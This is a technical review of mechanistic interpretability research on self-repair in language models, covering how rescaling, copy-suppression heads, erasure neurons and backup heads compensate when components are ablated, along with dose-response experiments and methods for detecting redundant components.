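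In mixture-of-experts models, many small networks called experts replace the single MLP in a layer, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) studied three such models in *From Observation to Intervention*. One of them, OLMoE, has 16 layers and uses 8 of 64 experts per layer for each token. The researchers removed up to seven of the eight active experts in a layer of OLMoE, starting with those the router weighted most heavily, and measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right next token.

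At the six layers tested, apart from the last, removing seven experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083, equivalent to an 8% fall in the right token's probability. At the last layer, removing two experts raised the average loss by 0.155, and removing seven raised it by 0.431, equivalent to a 35% fall. Even there, the loss on the median token rose by less than 0.02. Most of the increase came from a minority of tokens, and the loss on the worst-affected 5% rose by more than 2.6.

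The contrast would fit a model in which later layers compensate for missing experts, since only the final rescaling follows the last layer. But Engmann and colleagues did not compare the loss with the experts' direct effects, so the early experts may have contributed little. Removing one expert shifted the residual stream about 41 times as far at the last layer as at the first. The remaining expert may also have duplicated some of what the removed experts supplied.

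The amount of self-repair can change during training, so a model's size and architecture alone do not determine it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that during a model's fine-tuning on sentences like the one about Mary and John, self-repair of the name mover head 9.9 rose steadily and then changed abruptly. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) tracks the Hydra effect during training and shows that it emerges even in toy models. The paper summarizes the effect by the largest compensation between any two layers, which can show that compensation occurs somewhere but not how complete it is overall.

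The two main studies and the one by Ahmad and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. All three measured compensation within the prediction of a single token. A reasoning model might also recover from an ablation by correcting an error several sentences later, but these measures would not count that as self-repair.

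## By what mechanisms do other parts compensate?

The self-repair figure measures how much later parts of a model restored after an ablation, but not how they restored it. Researchers have identified four mechanisms: the rescaling of the residual stream before the logits, attention heads that suppress copied words, MLP neurons that partly cancel earlier outputs, and backup heads. In some cases another part takes over the ablated part's work, while in others a part merely stops suppressing the answer.

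### Rescaling the residual stream

The final rescaling divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the other components' outputs have a larger effect on the model's output.

Rushing and Nanda worked out the size of this effect for a last-layer head in a model like Pythia-1B, where only the rescaling can respond. Let r be the final stream, h the change that the ablation makes to it, and u the direction that raises the correct token's score. The logit is r·u/S before the ablation and (r + h)·u/S′ after it, where S′ is the new divisor. The part that comes from r equals the old logit multiplied by S/S′. The part that comes from h equals the change in the head's direct effect, measured at the old scale, multiplied by the same ratio. Subtracting the old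 logit gives

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct token's logit is 12, that ablation takes a head's direct effect from 0.5 to 0, and that S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then +0.24 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5, so the self-repair is 0.23, although no other component has changed its output. If the head's direct effect had been only 0.1, the logit would have risen by about 0.14, so overcorrection can occur without any component reacting to the loss.

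The division also enlarges the logits of wrong tokens that the model considers likely. Rushing and Nanda show that the correct token's gain over a rival is (S/S′ − 1) times the gap between their logits. When S/S′ is 1.02, the correct token gains 0.2 on a token 10 logits behind, but only 0.02 on one 1 logit behind. Rescaling can restore much of a logit but do little to help the model choose between two close candidates.

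Rushing and Nanda suggest that ablating a head shortens the residual stream because components often write in similar directions. When a head strongly raises the correct token's logit, its output probably points in a similar direction to much of what is already in the stream, whereas its output on an unrelated text probably doesn't. They tested a last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. LayerNorm's divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect had also been to raise it.

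Across many layers and models, the paper estimates that rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect. It treats this figure as a sign that rescaling has a substantial effect, not as a precise measurement. The figure covers only the 2% of tokens on which each head matters most. Because the paper caps each token's value at 100%, the same average could also arise if rescaling restored the whole direct effect or more on 30% of those tokens and nothing on the others. The paper also describes the figure as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a model restored half of a head's direct effect in total, and rescaling restored 30% of the direct effect, rescaling would account for 60% of the self-repair.

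Studies that measure the gap between a right and a wrong answer find a smaller role for rescaling, as expected, since rescaling enlarges only that gap. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed growing numbers of heads from GPT-2 XL on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Rescaling never restored more than 0.21 logits, and it slightly increased the damage when they removed more than about 140 heads. In their true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. Some neurons switched from opposing the right verdict to supporting it, which rescaling cannot cause because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. However, their intervention reverses a signal instead of removing it, so it does not necessarily shorten the stream. On true statements in Gemma and Qwen, the stream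 grew longer as they made the intervention stronger.

### Copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative heads that lower the logit of "Mary", has a similar effect on ordinary text, which they call copy suppression. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because the word is already in the context. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

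Researchers checked the head's weights to see whether it would suppress other words in the same way. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head attended most to a token when the residual stream contained only the direction that predicts it. For 84.7% of tokens, attending to the token made its logit one of the ten that the head lowered most. The researchers then restricted the head to suppressing only tokens that were both predicted and present in the context. On web text, this version preserved 76.9% of the original head's effect on the model's predictions.

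This behaviour produces self-repair without anything taking over from the ablated heads. The negative heads attend to "Mary" because the name movers predict it, so ablating the name movers leaves much less of a prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues tested this link by changing only what the negative heads received from the name movers, replacing it with outputs from sentences about other names. Both negative heads then attended about equally to "Mary" and "John".

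Suppose the name movers add 3 logits to "Mary" and the negative heads subtract 1, for a net gain of 2. If ablating the name movers removes both effects, the logit falls by 2 instead of 3. The formula gives a self-repair of 1, but no part of the model supports "Mary" more than before.

McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed from the intact run. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the later heads' total compensation, not 39% of what the name movers had contributed. Most of the rest came from heads that had not been suppressing "Mary" before the ablation.

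A suppressing head can restore only as much support for the answer as it was taking away. The suppressing heads that Gupta and colleagues identified subtracted about 25% of the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" in Pythia-410M and about 5% in Pythia-12B, so the larger model had much less suppression to release. They hypothesise that small models favour "Mary" too strongly in earlier layers and reduce this excess in later ones. In the four smaller Pythia models they tested, the average logit difference rose above its final value partway through the layers and then fell, whereas in the two largest it peaked at the end. However, the early peak disappears when "Mary" is compared with the average of all other tokens instead of with "John".

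### Erasure neurons

McGrath and colleagues had found that late MLP layers erase less after an earlier component is ablated, and Rushing and Nanda traced part of this effect to individual neurons. As with copy suppression, ablating the early component also stops the subtraction it had been causing.

A later component that subtracts from the logit can compensate for the loss of an earlier one only if it responds to that earlier component. If a third component drives both, the subtraction continues after the ablation, and the logit falls by the earlier component's full direct effect. A negative contribution in the intact model therefore doesn't by itself show that a component will compensate.

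To find neurons that perform erasure, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They took the 2% of tokens on which that layer compensated most, and for each token they selected the neuron that compensated most. This neuron usually had a negative direct effect in the intact run and a less negative one after the ablation. The layer as a whole often strongly supported the correct token, so measuring only its total contribution would have hidden the erasure.

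A few neurons can do a lot of the repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, and examined the tokens on which that head mattered most. On over 40% of these tokens, the neuron in the final layer that restored the most made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. But choosing neurons by how much they restored can exaggerate their importance, because smaller changes in the rest of the layer may cancel some of their effect. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 60% of the neurons in the final layer hardly change and that many of the others change slightly, in both directions.

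Some of this repair comes from neurons adding support for the right token rather than suppressing it less. In three of the four models examined, the neurons that restored the most had typically been lowering that token's logit before the ablation. In Llama-7B this was true of only the top neuron, so the next few must have restored the logit mainly by adding support, which is closer to what a backup head does.

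The neurons that compensate also change from one text to another. Rushing and Nanda took the tokens on which Pythia-160M compensated most strongly for the ablated head, and listed the ten neurons that restored the most on each. No neuron was in the top ten on more than 16% of those tokens. They suggest that different neurons erase different kinds of prediction. Head 10.7, by contrast, can suppress almost any word that appears in the context.

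### Backup heads

The way attention works explains why backup heads contribute little while the name movers are working. A head computes a query from the stream at the current position and compares it with a key computed at each earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that position. An earlier head that writes into the stream at the current position can therefore change where later heads attend.

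McDougall and colleagues used the weights of GPT-2 small to work out how the name movers affect later heads' attention. For each of 141 names, they calculated how copying that name would change a later head's attention to all 141. Copying a name increased the negative heads' attention to it and decreased the backup heads' attention to it. So when the name movers copy "Mary" at the word "to" in the intact model, the backup heads attend less to "Mary". Without the name movers, the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy it themselves.

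| Type of head | Effect of an earlier head copying "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends to "Mary" more | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup | Attends to "Mary" less | Raises the logit of "Mary" |

Most backup heads do not seem to respond to the prediction itself, although it would be the simplest signal for them to use. When a name mover copies "Mary", part of its output lies along the direction that raises the logit of "Mary". McDougall and colleagues removed only this part from what later heads used to compute their queries, keeping the final rescaling factor fixed. This should have activated any backup heads that respond to the prediction, but for most of them, the contribution to the logit difference hardly changed.

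A second test supported the same conclusion. McDougall and colleagues added increasing amounts of a name mover's output to the stream from which later heads compute their queries. When they added only the part along the "Mary" direction, the negative heads attended to "Mary" more as the amount grew, but the backup heads did not show the expected decrease in attention. The signal that inhibits the backup heads must therefore be mostly in the rest of the name mover's output. The researchers don't know what that remaining part represents, but it also affects the negative heads, so copy suppression doesn't depend on the prediction alone.

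Rushing and Nanda suggest that a head may also write a signal that its task is complete, which keeps later heads from repeating it. This fits a broader idea they call the iterative inference hypothesis, in which many layers each improve on a running guess at the next token. Compensation would then be a side effect, because removing the first head would also remove its signal, and a later head would do the task instead. As evidence, they added the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium to that same head's input. The head's direct effect fell further as they added more. But other heads contributed more when given their own output, and some showed a mixture of both responses.

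In the Pythia models, backup heads may respond indirectly to the loss of the heads that copy the answer, by reacting to changes in other components that also read from those heads. When Gupta and colleagues removed the copying heads' outputs only from the inputs of selected later heads, the backup heads showed almost no increase, although they did respond when the copying heads were ablated completely. The researchers chose as backups the heads that responded most to the ablation, so these may not work like the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

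Rescaling explains only a small part of the backup effect. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name mover heads in GPT-2 small but kept the normalisation factors at their original values, the known backup heads still showed about 80% of their usual growth.

### How much each mechanism restores

The mechanisms can operate together, and Gupta and colleagues measured how much each contributed on sentences like the one about Mary and John. When they zeroed ten copying heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Of this, reduced suppression supplied 0.32, other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51, and rescaling supplied 0.14.

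They then compared six Pythia models after removing about 0.8 logits of direct contribution from each. The figures below are averages over 2,000 sentences, in logits. A negative value in the last column means the logit difference rose.

| Model | Contribution removed | Reduced suppression | Other heads | MLP layers | Rescaling | Remaining fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
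| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models recovered slightly more than they had lost, while the three larger ones recovered 32% to 46% of the loss. This suggests self-repair becomes less complete as models grow, at least for this task in the Pythia family.

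The larger models can still have backup heads even though the table shows low values for other heads. When Gupta and colleagues held 34 responding heads in the 12B model at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.30. That is about four times the net contribution of the other heads in the table. The table sums increases and decreases, so some heads may have cancelled out what others restored.

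One mechanism can also replace another. In the 1B model, almost all of the increase came from a single head, yet holding that head at its original output lowered the logit difference by only another 0.10. When the researchers also held the suppressing heads at their original outputs, the fall grew to 0.82, about as much as the removed contribution. The backup head probably restores the prediction of "Mary" normally, which keeps the suppressing heads active. When the backup head is held fixed, the suppressing heads probably suppress less instead.

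### Which mechanisms involve a second capable part?

Two parts have redundant functions only if each can do the job. Backup heads meet this condition because they can find the right name in the sentence and copy it to the output. In GPT-2 small, ablating the name mover heads releases the backup heads from an influence that was holding them back. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this influence already operates in proportion to the name movers' signal, so the ablation doesn't switch anything on. Even if they are right, the backup heads can still supply the name.

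Rescaling multiplies whatever the remaining components have written, whether or not any of them could have found the answer. If several of them already supported "Mary", the model had some redundancy before the ablation, and rescaling only amplified their support.

Copy-suppression heads and erasure neurons compensate by lowering the answer's logit less once the earlier support for it has gone. They don't replace that support, so if nothing else in the model could identify "Mary", the weaker suppression would not enable the model to do so.

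Whether a head counts as a backup depends on the function being considered. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, can back each other up in suppressing copied words. When head 10.7 is missing, a copied word keeps its high logit until head 11.10 suppresses it. Neither head can replace the name movers, which do the copying.

We can't tell from a self-repair figure how much functional redundancy a model has. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B both restored more than they lost on the same sentences. In the 410M model, about four-fifths of the restoration came from reduced suppression and rescaling, while in the 1B model almost all of it came from other heads, and mostly from one.

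## Does the model respond to damage, or was the compensation already there?

When a researcher removes an attention head from a language model, later parts of the model make up for some of the loss. McGrath and colleagues found this surprising because heads aren't removed in ordinary use or in training without dropout, so the model seems to use parameters to protect against damage that never occurs. Either training favors this protection in some way that isn't obvious, or the compensation is a by-product of what the model does on every input.

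### Does training reward robustness to damage?

McGrath and colleagues suggest that components may sometimes fail during training. Each training step changes all of a network's weights at once, so a step that improves predictions on one batch of text could damage a working head. If this happened often enough, training would favour a network with a backup for that head, because it would keep making good predictions. They call such failures "natural dropout", since they would act like dropout even though nobody had added it.

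Natural dropout would explain why a model trained without ordinary dropout still compensates. But McGrath and colleagues stress that this is a conjecture, and they offer no evidence that training steps break components. They also mention an alternative that others have suggested, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. They do not say how superposition would lead to compensation.

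Damage to a model's input is easier to study than damage to its parts. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers without MLPs only on uncorrupted arithmetic sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They then tested whether the models could still predict the next number when some of the earlier ones were corrupted. The larger, 10-layer model kept 50% accuracy with up to 40% of the numbers corrupted.

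Further training on sequences with half the numbers corrupted raised that limit from 40% to 90%, and accuracy on clean sequences barely changed. So training on damage increases tolerance of damage, as the natural dropout conjecture assumes, but a good deal of tolerance appears without it. One likely reason is that these sequences repeat the same information, so a few undamaged neighbours are enough to work out, for example, that the numbers rise by 2.

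Garg and Beck don't explain why training on clean sequences produces recovery from corrupted inputs, which they describe as related to compensation after an ablation but distinct from it. They also removed up to all eight heads from one layer at a time while the model processed corrupted sequences, and accuracy stayed close to its previous level on average. Accuracy alone can't show whether other layers compensated or the missing heads had contributed little.

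### Accidents of an unnatural state

Perhaps self-repair is only an accident of the experiment, and training has no reason to produce it. Rushing and Nanda point out that an ablation can put a model into an internal state that no input would produce. Training never shaped what later layers do in such a state, so they may behave erratically and may happen to raise the right token's logit.

Rescaling is Rushing and Nanda's clearest example of uninteresting self-repair. It restores part of a logit only because removing a head usually shortens the residual stream. They think many other instances may be equally uninteresting, but they don't claim that all are, since they estimate that rescaling explains only about 30% of self-repair. To keep a model closer to its normal states, they recommend either holding the rescaling factor fixed or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the stream's length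 the most.

If this objection explained most self-repair, the compensation should largely disappear when an intervention uses only values that real inputs produce.

### Iterative inference

The explanation Rushing and Nanda explore in most detail starts from how a prediction forms. Multiplying the residual stream by the unembedding matrix partway through the network gives an early version of the model's prediction. These early versions tend to approach the final one gradually, as many components add to the right token's logit. A model can stay fairly accurate without its last layer.

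Under the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer reduces the error in a running guess at the next token. The alternative is that each layer computes something a particular later layer needs. If several heads can correct the same error, a later one will correct it when the first is missing, so the model can compensate for damage without a mechanism specifically for that purpose.

The hypothesis predicts that a head will do less when its work already appears to be done. The heads that Rushing and Nanda call self-repressing fit this prediction, since they contributed less after receiving their own output. But the self-reinforcing heads contributed more, and it's hard to see why a head that corrects errors would do more once the correction is in place.

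The name mover experiments give mixed support to the hypothesis that heads correct a running guess. Heads in different layers can all move names, and the later ones do less when the earlier ones have acted, which fits the hypothesis. However, heads that correct a guess should respond to the guess itself, and most backup heads don't respond to the part of the name movers' output that predicts "Mary". Their behaviour fits better with a separate signal that the task is complete.

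Other heads, such as the S-inhibition heads, don't fit the hypothesis at all, because they are a step in a chain and do not refine a guess. Anecdotal evidence that previous token and induction heads lack self-repair also counts against it. Rushing and Nanda add that spreading some tasks over many layers may take too many of a model's resources. They call the hypothesis speculative and expect it to cover only part of what heads do.

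### Ablation as a dose

None of these explanations settles whether a later component switches on when an earlier one fails or has been adjusting to it all along. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish these possibilities because it tests the earlier component only when it is working normally and when it is replaced. Ahmad and colleagues argue in "Every Ablation Is a Dose" that we also need to test the states in between.

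In their true-or-false task, each statement has a partner that differs only in the fact it asserts, as "Paris is the capital of France" differs from "Rome is the capital of France". They varied the one or two core neurons in each model that carry about half of the verdict. Let a be a core neuron's value on one statement, a′ its value on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. At dose d, the researchers set the neuron to

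m + (d/2) × (a − a′)

At a dose of +1, the neuron has its ordinary value. At 0, it has the midpoint value, which carries no information about which of the two statements the model is reading. At −1, it has the value it would take on the other statement, so its signal is reversed. Doses below −1 push the reversal past any value the pair produces.

Every standard ablation corresponds to some dose, but the researcher usually doesn't know which. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, with a midpoint of 2. Zero ablation is then a dose of −2 on the true statement, which pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does. On the false statement, zero ablation is a dose of +2, which strengthens the correct verdict.

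Mean ablation is close to dose 0 on average, but when a neuron's values on the two statements are nearly equal, a small change becomes a large dose, which reached a size of 5.1 in this study. Resample ablation with other statements from the same task is about equally likely to change little or to reverse the signal, depending on whether the replacement comes from a statement of the same kind or the opposite kind. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that some of the apparent noise in self-repair comes from giving a different dose each time. They did not test this on ordinary text, where Rushing and Nanda found a lot of scatter.

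### Counterweights and relays

The later units in the study are single neurons or similarly small parts, each adding a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. To measure what a unit contributed at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues replaced its value with the one it had on the partner statement, where the core neurons received the mirror-image dose. The unit's contribution, E, is how much this replacement lowered the model's margin in favour of the right verdict. E includes the unit's effects through other parts of the model, which a direct effect leaves out.

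They found that for most units, E followed an approximately straight line:

E(dose) = own + gain × dose

Here "own" is what the unit contributes at dose 0, when the core neurons no longer distinguish the two statements. The gain is how much its contribution changes per unit of dose. A unit with a negative gain is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core signal weakens. A unit with a positive gain is a relay, which passes on the core signal and so contributes less as that signal weakens.

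The table shows three neurons in Mistral, with contributions calculated from the fitted lines in logits.

| Neuron | Type | Own | Gain | Dose +1 (intact) | Dose 0 | Dose −1 (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8773, layer 31 | Counterweight | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.791 | −0.393 | 0.005 |
| 4907, layer 24 | Counterweight | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.188 |
| 5072, layer 24 | Relay | 0.070 | 0.042 | 0.112 | 0.070 | 0.028 |

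Neuron 8773 pushes the intact model away from the right verdict. Removing the core signal halves this push, so the neuron compensates by interfering less, like the erasure neurons that Rushing and Nanda found. Neuron 4907 contributes almost nothing in the intact model. On the fitted line, this contribution is the sum of 0.095 from other sources and −0.093 that depends on the core signal. Removing the core signal leaves the 0.095, so the neuron looks like a backup even though nothing has to switch on.

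So weaker suppression and support from a second source remain distinct under the law, even though both can produce a counterweight. In both cases, the dependence on the core neurons existed before the damage, but only a unit like neuron 4907 can also support the right answer without them.

### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues used the four models' weights to choose the 81 later units, based on which words each unit promotes or suppresses. They fixed the list before trying any dose. Earlier searches had mostly selected components for compensating, which made it hard to see what those components were doing beforehand.

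The researchers fitted each line to the results at doses +1, 0 and −1, using the same gain for true and false statements but allowing a different value of "own" for each. They say a unit follows the law, meaning that it responds to the dose, if its gain is reliably different from zero. This was true of 68 units, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Another seven had gains indistinguishable from zero, and six narrowly missed the threshold.

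A nonzero gain shows that a unit's contribution depends on the dose, but not that it does so linearly. To test for linearity, the researchers fixed the fitted lines, then ran doses of +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained from 65% of the variance in the new results (in Mistral) to 91% (in Llama). With a single value of "own" for both kinds of statement, the predictions for Mistral would have been worse than using each unit's average.

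These new doses lie between the ones used for fitting, so any smooth curve should predict the responses to them fairly well. A quadratic curve had only about a sixth of the straight line's squared error, though it bent only slightly. Beyond full reversal, most units' responses levelled off and a straight line no longer fit. The evidence supports a smooth response that is nearly linear within the natural range, and counts against a sharp switch at a common threshold.

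The result is weaker evidence about individual statements, because each point is an average over roughly 500 to 600 pairs. If a neuron switched on abruptly but at a different dose for each pair, the average could still be close to a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that have almost no gain in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

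The weights provide some independent evidence that the dependence is built in. For each unit, the researchers measured how closely the core neuron's output vector aligned with the weights the unit uses to read the residual stream. Units with closer alignment tended to have larger gains, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. However, alignment does not distinguish counterweights from relays, and it correlates about equally well with the size of the unit's contribution in the intact model.

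This compensation arises during pretraining. In Qwen, the later units restored 22% to 27% of the lost margin before instruction tuning, compared with 9% to 10% afterwards. If training favors this kind of compensation, it must do so while the model learns to predict text.

The results also weaken the objection that self-repair is only a side effect of putting the model in an unnatural state. Between doses +1 and −1, each core neuron stays between the values it takes on two real statements, and most of the later units still respond. The results don't rule the objection out, because combining a core value from one statement with the rest of a run on another may create a state that no input produces.

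### The same test on the name movers

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, using 300 sentence pairs with the two names swapped. They applied the doses to name mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 and measured ten heads in the next two layers. The seven heads that followed the law were all counterweights.

They included the third name mover, 10.0, the negative head 10.7, and five heads that the study classes as backups. One of those five, 11.6, is not among the eight backups that Wang and colleagues named. Head 10.7 had a gain of −0.89, about seven times that of the next strongest head, 11.2, which agrees with the copy suppression account.

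The other three heads did not fit this pattern. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 hardly responded. As the core signal weakened, head 11.10, the second negative head, contributed less at first and then more. Its response became nearly linear when the researchers treated head 10.7 as part of the core and applied the doses to it too. They conclude that head 10.7 had been absorbing much of the signal that would otherwise have affected 11.10. A head's gain can therefore depend on which other heads can respond.

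The dose is easy to define in both tasks because each has two possible answers and a signal that the researchers can reverse by swapping one statement or sentence for its partner. Open-ended text may have thousands of plausible next tokens and no natural opposite of the current input. Ahmad and colleagues outline how a dose could work with more than two classes, but they have not tested whether the law holds there.

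### Why the estimates for rescaling differ

The 4.5% ceiling on rescaling in the dose experiments is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of about 30%. Their figure is a share of a head's direct effect, measured on ordinary text, while the 4.5% is a share of the change in a unit's contribution to a true-or-false margin. Ahmad and colleagues checked one prominent counterweight in each of three models, using 50 pairs of statements per model.

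The maximum came from Qwen at a dose of −7, far outside the natural range. At a dose of −1, rescaling explained at most 0.6% of the change. The check by Ahmad and colleagues shows that these counterweights would exist without rescaling. They say it does not apply to ablations that delete a component, so it gives no reason to revise the earlier estimate.

### Layers that partly cancel each other

Whole layers can also oppose one another in an ordinary run. Patrawala and colleagues found this between neighbouring layers in five of the seven model families they studied. To test whether the later layer in each pair was responding to the earlier one, they scaled the earlier layer's contribution to the later layer's input from zero to twice its normal size.

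The later layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the strength of the contribution. When the contribution was missing, some layers, mostly early ones, wrote in its direction. The results at intermediate strengths show a gradual adjustment, much like that of the counterweights. Comparing only the intact run with the removal would instead suggest that one layer had taken over from another. Patrawala and colleagues caution that the extreme strengths are unnatural and that a separate self-repair mechanism might explain the change of direction.

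The opposition is selective. The researchers calculated how a layer would respond to small changes in its input along the directions that made up the largest part of the previous layer's contribution. The layer cancelled some of these directions almost exactly and amplified others by about half. If it only scaled down everything the previous layer had written, all directions would shrink by a similar amount.

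Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several possible features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might remove the wrong ones. They did not test this idea directly, but it fits their finding that the reversals become more frequent later in a text, where there is more context to use. The number of reversals per token rises by about one for every 1,000 tokens.

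On this account, training produces the reversals because they help the model interpret its input, and any compensation after an ablation is a side effect. The reversals are at least learned, since in OLMo 7B the pattern was absent after 5% of training, had begun to appear by 21%, and grew stronger after that. The study leaves open whether the reversals are an efficient way to compute or a consequence of the architecture's constraints.

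Reversal between neighbouring layers can't be the general cause of self-repair, because GPT-2 lacks the pattern. Compensation can also skip a layer, as it did from attention layer 18 to layer 20 in the Chinchilla model. Some heads in GPT-2 small do oppose each other, such as the name movers and head 10.7, but averaging everything that two whole layers write could easily hide this.

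## How can a part's role be measured when other parts cover for it?

Suppose that two attention heads can each give the right answer an advantage of 3 logits over its closest rival. Removing either head leaves the advantage unchanged, because the other still supplies the 3 logits, but removing both lowers it by 3. A researcher who ablates one head at a time will give both a score of zero and look elsewhere for the source of the advantage.

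To detect the two heads, we have to compare the joint ablation with the single ones. If the effect of an ablation is the amount by which it lowers the advantage, then

interaction = (effect of removing both) − (effect of removing A) − (effect of removing B)

In the example, the interaction is 3 − 0 − 0 = 3. It would be zero if each head added 1.5 logits independently. It would be negative if a later component needed both heads, because removing either one would eliminate all 3 logits and removing the other would have no further effect.

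| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Each head adds 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Both heads are needed | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

The name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small are close to the case in the first row. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28 and removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.30. Removing all eleven lowered it by 1.30, so the interaction between the two groups is 0.72. The duplicate token heads and induction heads are closer to the case in the last row. In Wang and colleagues' isolated circuit, removing either group lowered the logit difference by more than two-thirds, so the separate losses add up to more than the full logit difference.

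Testing pairs of heads can miss redundancy among three or more. If three heads could each supply the 3 logits, removing any two would leave the third to supply them, so every pair would have an interaction of zero. Detecting the redundancy would require removing all three.

### Overdetermination and pre-emption

Even a complete set of ablation results leaves open how two heads share the work. At least two arrangements would produce the first row of the table:

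- A and B both write a signal on every run, and a later component adds 3 logits if it receives at least one of them.
- A adds the 3 logits itself, and its output keeps B inactive. Without A, B becomes active and adds 3 logits instead.

Philosophers of causation have separate names for these cases. In overdetermination, two causes act together, either of which would have been enough, as when two bullets hit a man's heart at the same moment. In pre-emption, as *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) defines it, two routes could each have produced the outcome, but one operates and the other is blocked, as when a poisoned man dies of a stab wound before the poison works. Duplicates that feed a component needing only one of them fit overdetermination, and backup heads fit pre-emption.

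A simple test of causation is whether the outcome would have been different without the candidate cause. This test fails in both cases because the man would have died anyway. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern's modified definition of actual causation allows a more careful test, in which we may hold some of the other variables at their actual values and check whether changing the candidate changes the outcome. If the outcome changes only when several variables are changed together, the smallest sufficient set of them counts as the cause.

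In the backup arrangement, B contributed nothing in the actual run. If we hold its contribution at zero and remove A, the advantage falls by 3, so A caused the advantage. Removing B while A works changes nothing under any such test, so B was not a cause. In the duplicate arrangement, holding B at its actual value keeps its signal in place, so removing A still changes nothing. Only removing both heads changes the outcome, so the pair is the cause and each head is only part of it.

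Gong and colleagues ran something close to a controlled version of this test by holding the backups at their original outputs. The logit difference then fell by about 0.85 in total, three times as much as when the backups could change.

Pre-emption is an imperfect fit, because the philosophical examples are usually all or nothing, while the backup heads already contributed something in the intact model. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter, the backups' outputs grew by about 4% of their original size at each step, with no sudden switch. The philosophical definitions are also disputed. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) writes that the exact meaning of "preemption" and "overdetermination" tends to remain elusive, and argues that the two main theories in the tradition Halpern helped found violate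 a constraint that any such theory should meet.

### Why gradients can miss a backup

Ablating a large model's components one by one takes a separate run for each, so researchers often use gradients to estimate the effects with less computation. A component's gradient is the rate at which the answer's logit changes when the component's output changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the output gives an estimate of the component's contribution. This estimate assumes that the rate stays constant as the output goes from its normal value to zero.

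Gong and colleagues prove that this can fail completely for a backup. Applied to the two heads, the formula in their proof becomes

advantage = 3 × [a + (1 − a) × b]

where a and b are 1 when A and B work and 0 when they are missing. The advantage is 3 if either head works and 0 if neither does. The gradient for b is 3 × (1 − a), which is zero as long as A works. A head with no connection to the answer also has a gradient of zero, and removing it alone also changes nothing. So B looks exactly like an irrelevant head until A is gone, when its gradient jumps to 3. The gradient for a is 3 × (1 − b), so A looks irrelevant too.

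The proof covers every score that depends only on a component's own output, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model, but not scores that compare components with one another. Backups in real models are rarely completely inactive, so experiments are needed to measure how badly the covered scores perform in practice.

### Conditional co-ablation

If B's importance appears only after A is gone, the obvious remedy is to remove A first. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set of components already known to matter, which they call the primary set. They measure the effect of ablating each other component twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary set already missing. They then rank the components by how much the effect grew:

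score = (size of effect with the primary set missing) − (size of effect in the intact model)

Subtracting the intact effect matters because some components are important in both conditions. Large damage from removing a head is therefore not enough to show that the head is a backup.

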